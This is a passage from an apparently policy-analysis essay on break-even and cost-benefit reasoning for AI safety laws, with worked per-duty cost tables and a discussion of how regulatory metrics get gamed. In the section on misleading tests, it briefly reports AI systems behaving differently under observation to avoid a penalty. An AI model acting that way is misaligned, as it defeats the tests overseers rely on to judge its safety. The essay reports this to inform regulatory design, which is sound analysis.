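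Danial Lashkari of the New York Federal Reserve raises other doubts in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* He asks whether such survey answers suffer from framing effects and overconfidence, and quotes critics who think the survey itself invites alarm. He also points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how fast companies develop AI. Jones treats safety spending as separate from AI development, so his model leaves out the benefits that a slower pace would postpone. For comparison, Lashkari puts American spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

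Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion from a smaller programme. They propose that the American government spend less than $400 billion over a decade on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and they assume this would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps:

1. If 5 billion of 9 billion people die, each American has a 5/9 chance of being among them. A cut of 0.1 points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
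2. At $7 million a life, the lowest official value, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

The programme passes by a wide margin with deliberately cautious inputs. With inputs they consider more realistic, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

These results provide little evidence about AI rules in particular. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs add up to about $320 billion. At most $10 billion of that goes to AI safety and governance, and it pays for research, not for companies' compliance. On their cautious assumptions, $10 billion would have to lower the chance of catastrophe over the decade by about 0.0016 percentage points, or one in 65,000, to be worth spending. They also present the 0.1-point figure as a plausible judgement rather than deriving it from data.

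Estimates of how much safety a dollar buys differ widely. On Jones's curve, spending $400 billion lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate is 22 times as large, though it covers more dangers. Jones's curve also implies that the first $31 billion removes only 0.07% of the removable risk, which is implausible if some cheap precautions, such as securing a model's weights, provide most of the benefit. Nobody has measured either figure, so neither can establish whether a particular law is worthwhile.

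The cost of a single duty is easier to estimate. *Position* (2025) proposes that frontier laboratories release a small "analog" of each large model, trained to imitate it, so that outside researchers can study it. Making one would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training the large model. The paper describes benefits such as faster safety research and more outside scrutiny, but does not put a value on them.

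Break-even analysis can show how much a rule would have to reduce risk to justify its cost. If ten developers each released three analogs a year, the annual cost would be $2.8 million. Lowering the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.00028 percentage points would cover it. An estimator should also add what developers would lose if rivals learned from the analogs, which might well exceed the cost of making them.

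### Ranking single duties

A law can be worth its total cost even if one of its duties is not. The table below breaks down the ten-developer example by duty and adds invented safety gains. Cutting the annual probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points is worth $10 million a year.

| Duty | Extra cost | Cut in yearly probability | Value of the cut | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
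| Evaluations | $12m | 0.0040 points | $40m | $3.33 |
| Outside audit | $20m | 0.0030 points | $30m | $1.50 |
| Safety staff | $4.8m | 0.0005 points | $5m | $1.04 |
| One-week wait for approval | $105m | 0.0020 points | $20m | $0.19 |

The first three duties cost $36.8 million and are worth $75 million. Adding the fourth, the wait, raises the total cost to $141.8 million and the total value to $95 million. The law as a whole therefore costs more than it is worth, and a legislator who saw only the totals might reject all four duties, although three are worth having.

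The ranking has to use the safety each duty adds beyond what developers already do. A duty that all ten developers already meet, such as publishing a system card, costs almost nothing and adds almost nothing unless one of them would have stopped without the law. A low cost is therefore a weak argument for a law that consists mostly of such duties.

When developers already do some of the work a law requires, the law's cost and benefit both shrink, but not necessarily in proportion. Developers probably run the most informative tests first, so the extra tests a law requires would add less safety than the average test. However, the law has the most effect on the developers who test least, and they may be the most dangerous.

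The value of one duty can also depend on another. An auditor who checks evaluations has little to do if nobody runs any. Suppose that without the evaluations, the audit would cut the probability by only 0.0005 points. It would then cost $20 million for a benefit worth $5 million, so a legislator who removed the evaluations to save money should remove the audit too.

Other duties are substitutes. If the auditor repeats the developer's own tests, the repeat tests add only what the first ones missed, so the two duties together are worth less than the table suggests. Estimators can deal with both problems by comparing whole packages of duties. Four duties make only 16 possible combinations, so estimators can go through them one by one.

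Compliance also costs more if it takes people away from safety research. Suppose each of the ten developers moves two researchers, each paid $500,000, to writing reports for regulators. The estimate already includes their $10 million in pay. If their research was worth three times that to the public, the true cost is $30 million. The extra $20 million raises the cost of the law without delays to $56.8 million, and the cut it needs from 0.0037 to 0.0057 points. The loss is smaller if developers can hire other people to write the reports, and some required work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, is also a kind of safety research.

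### Measures of benefit and how people game them

Regulators can't observe the catastrophes a rule prevents, so they need something they can count. Companies or auditors can look better on each of the obvious measures without making anything safer.

| Measure | How to game it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that auditors find | Report trivial faults, or leave easy ones to find | Plant known faults and count how many the auditors catch |
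| Incidents that companies report | Define an incident narrowly, or stop looking | Compare with reports from customers and whistleblowers |
| Safety tests that models pass | Train the model on the tests | Keep some tests secret |
| Time taken to fix a fault | Close the record before the fault is gone | Retest a sample |
| Promises that companies keep | Promise less | Publish each change to the promises |

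Planting faults lets a regulator estimate how many real faults an audit misses, as well as check honesty. If a regulator hides 20 known faults in a model's safeguards and the auditors find 12, they have found 60% of them. If they also find 30 real faults, there were probably about 50 in total. If the audits cost $20 million and the 30 real faults are serious, each one cost about $670,000 to find. Finding a fault is worthwhile at that cost if it had more than a 1 in 1.5 million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones, the auditors have found less than 60% of the real faults, and more remain than the estimate suggests.

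Tests can mislead even when people don't deliberately exploit them. Shulman and Thornley mention documented cases of AI systems that behaved differently under observation to avoid a penalty. A rising pass rate could therefore mean that models are safer or that they are better at recognising a test.

Counts of reported incidents are as ambiguous as the rise in medical device reports was, because a law that works should increase the count in its first years. Bommasani and colleagues recommend reporting systems for harm that appears after a model's release, mainly so that governments can learn what goes wrong and which existing regulators could act. That is a better use of the counts than judging a law by them.

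A recent example of a gamed score comes from the American government. A 2025 executive order, with compliance instructions in the White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025), requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one. The administration then reported 129 repeals for each new regulation and savings of $211.8 billion. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that officials had counted all 646 deregulatory actions but only the significant new rules. Of the 646, 428 were guidance documents, letters and similar papers. Counting only changes to the regulations themselves lowers the ratio to 43 to one.

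The savings were doubtful too. The Treasury claimed $128.6 billion, mostly for declaring old tax guidance obsolete, including some about laws that Congress had repealed years before. Nobody could have been spending much to comply with guidance on repealed laws. The centre could not check the figures in detail because the administration had not published the worksheets behind them. For AI laws, publishing the calculation behind every claimed fault, incident or saving would be an easy precaution.

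### Objections

If a possible loss is large enough, any law passes a break-even test, because even a tiny reduction in the loss's probability justifies the law's cost. Under Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, the American lives lost in a global catastrophe are worth about $1,270 trillion, so the $36.8 million law breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of catastrophe by one in 35 million. No one can tell whether an audit lowers the probability by that much, and it might raise it, for example by taking researchers away from safety work.

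The objection is right when break-even analysis is used alone, because a required effect that small no longer separates good laws from bad ones. An analyst should say so, and then ask how the law would work. A study in *Regulatory Benefits*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, judges American rules by two questions that also suit AI laws: whether the agency has shown that a systemic problem exists, and whether it has explained how the rule would fix it. An agency could explain how checking that a developer has locked down its model weights would help, but not how a form that nobody reads would.

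Part of the difficulty comes from counting future people. Shulman and Thornley argue that if the loss of all future generations is an overwhelming moral loss, governments should impose extreme costs on living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject. Their own test counts only what living people would pay to protect themselves, so the total stays within what people can afford. But the test can't be applied without some estimate of the risk.

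An applicant whom a hiring system rejects because of her ethnicity has been wronged, but a cost-benefit calculation could still approve the system if it saved employers enough money. EU law instead requires that a measure limiting a fundamental right be suitable and go no further than necessary. The Jacques Delors Centre argues that the Commission failed to show this for its 2025 digital amendments, because it considered no alternatives and no negative effects. The Centre thinks lawmakers would probably have to show that less restrictive options were not feasible.

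Costs still matter once a right has set the minimum level of protection. If three ways of checking a hiring system protect applicants equally well, a government has no reason to choose the most expensive. It can choose between them by comparing cost per unit of protection, without putting a price on the right itself. The choice is harder when one check protects applicants slightly better at ten times the cost, and legislators then have to make a political judgement that no formula can replace.

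**Counting only costs favours deregulation.** The US Environmental Protection Agency moved in this direction in January 2026, when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. It made the change in a rule that weakened limits on power plant turbines. According to ABC News (2026), the agency said the estimates were too uncertain and that it would keep quantifying emissions until it trusted the modelling. Its administrator said it would still consider lives saved when setting limits. Critics quoted in OPB's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) said the change could make rules easier to roll back.

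A benefit with an uncertain value then counts as zero in the total, while the costs, which are also uncertain, still count. The White House office that reviews regulations has gone further for repeals. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) describes an October 2025 memo that cuts the review of deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28 and lists benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, such as more private freedom. Stuart Shapiro, who wrote the article and once worked in that office, thinks that a future president who favours regulation now has little reason to require detailed analysis either.

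The Jacques Delors Centre makes the same complaint about the EU's savings estimates, and notes that under the Commission's own manual, officials should also assess a change's benefits and indirect costs. For example, the staff paper included the money companies would save without the duty to train staff in AI, but assumed governments would offer training instead, presumably at some cost. It also left out the harm people might suffer while the high-risk rules were delayed.

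Break-even analysis also works on repeals, and an official could have done it for the delay in a few minutes. The Commission estimated that the delay would save at most €204 million a year, or about €27,500 for each of the 7,425 companies that it thinks develop high-risk AI. If one company in ten did €275,000 more harm a year without the rules, the harm would cancel the saving. A single wrong decision by a credit-scoring or recruitment system costs far less than that, but such a system can make thousands of them.

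It may be better to wait, because governments will know more about AI risk in a few years and a law they pass too early may regulate the wrong thing. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI, quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks". He fears losing the extraordinary benefits of continued progress.

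Whether to wait depends largely on whether people can undo the harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that new models are dangerous enough to cause $1 billion of harm a year, and that researchers will know the answer within a year. Requiring approval of every release would prevent the harm but cost $246.8 million a year. Adopting the rule now would prevent an expected $100 million of harm in the first year, less than half of the cost. In that case, a government should wait and adopt the rule only if the danger proves real.

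Now suppose the harm can't be undone, because a stolen or published model stays in circulation and does $1 billion of damage a year for five years. One year without the rule then costs $5 billion if the danger is real, or $500 million on average. The government should adopt the rule at once and repeal it if the danger turns out not to be real. Bommasani and colleagues accept that powerful AI could cause irreversible harm, but note that experts disagree on how likely it is.

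Lashkari mentions a more cautious rule for cases where the probabilities are in doubt, which is to choose the policy with the best result under the worst plausible probability. The rule favours early action if the worst case is a catastrophe. It gives less guidance if early action could also do grave harm, such as delaying a cure for cancer by years.

The effects of a law can be hard to undo too. If it is repealed, companies don't get back what they spent setting up a quality management system, and start-ups that closed don't reopen. This is a reason to begin with duties that cost little and produce information. In the example where the harm can be undone, learning the truth after a year is worth about $75 million a year from then on, since there is a 10% chance that the government will adopt a rule with a net benefit of $753 million. An incident-reporting duty that cost $5 million a year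 would be worth having if it revealed the truth when it would not otherwise come out, even if the reports themselves never prevented an accident.
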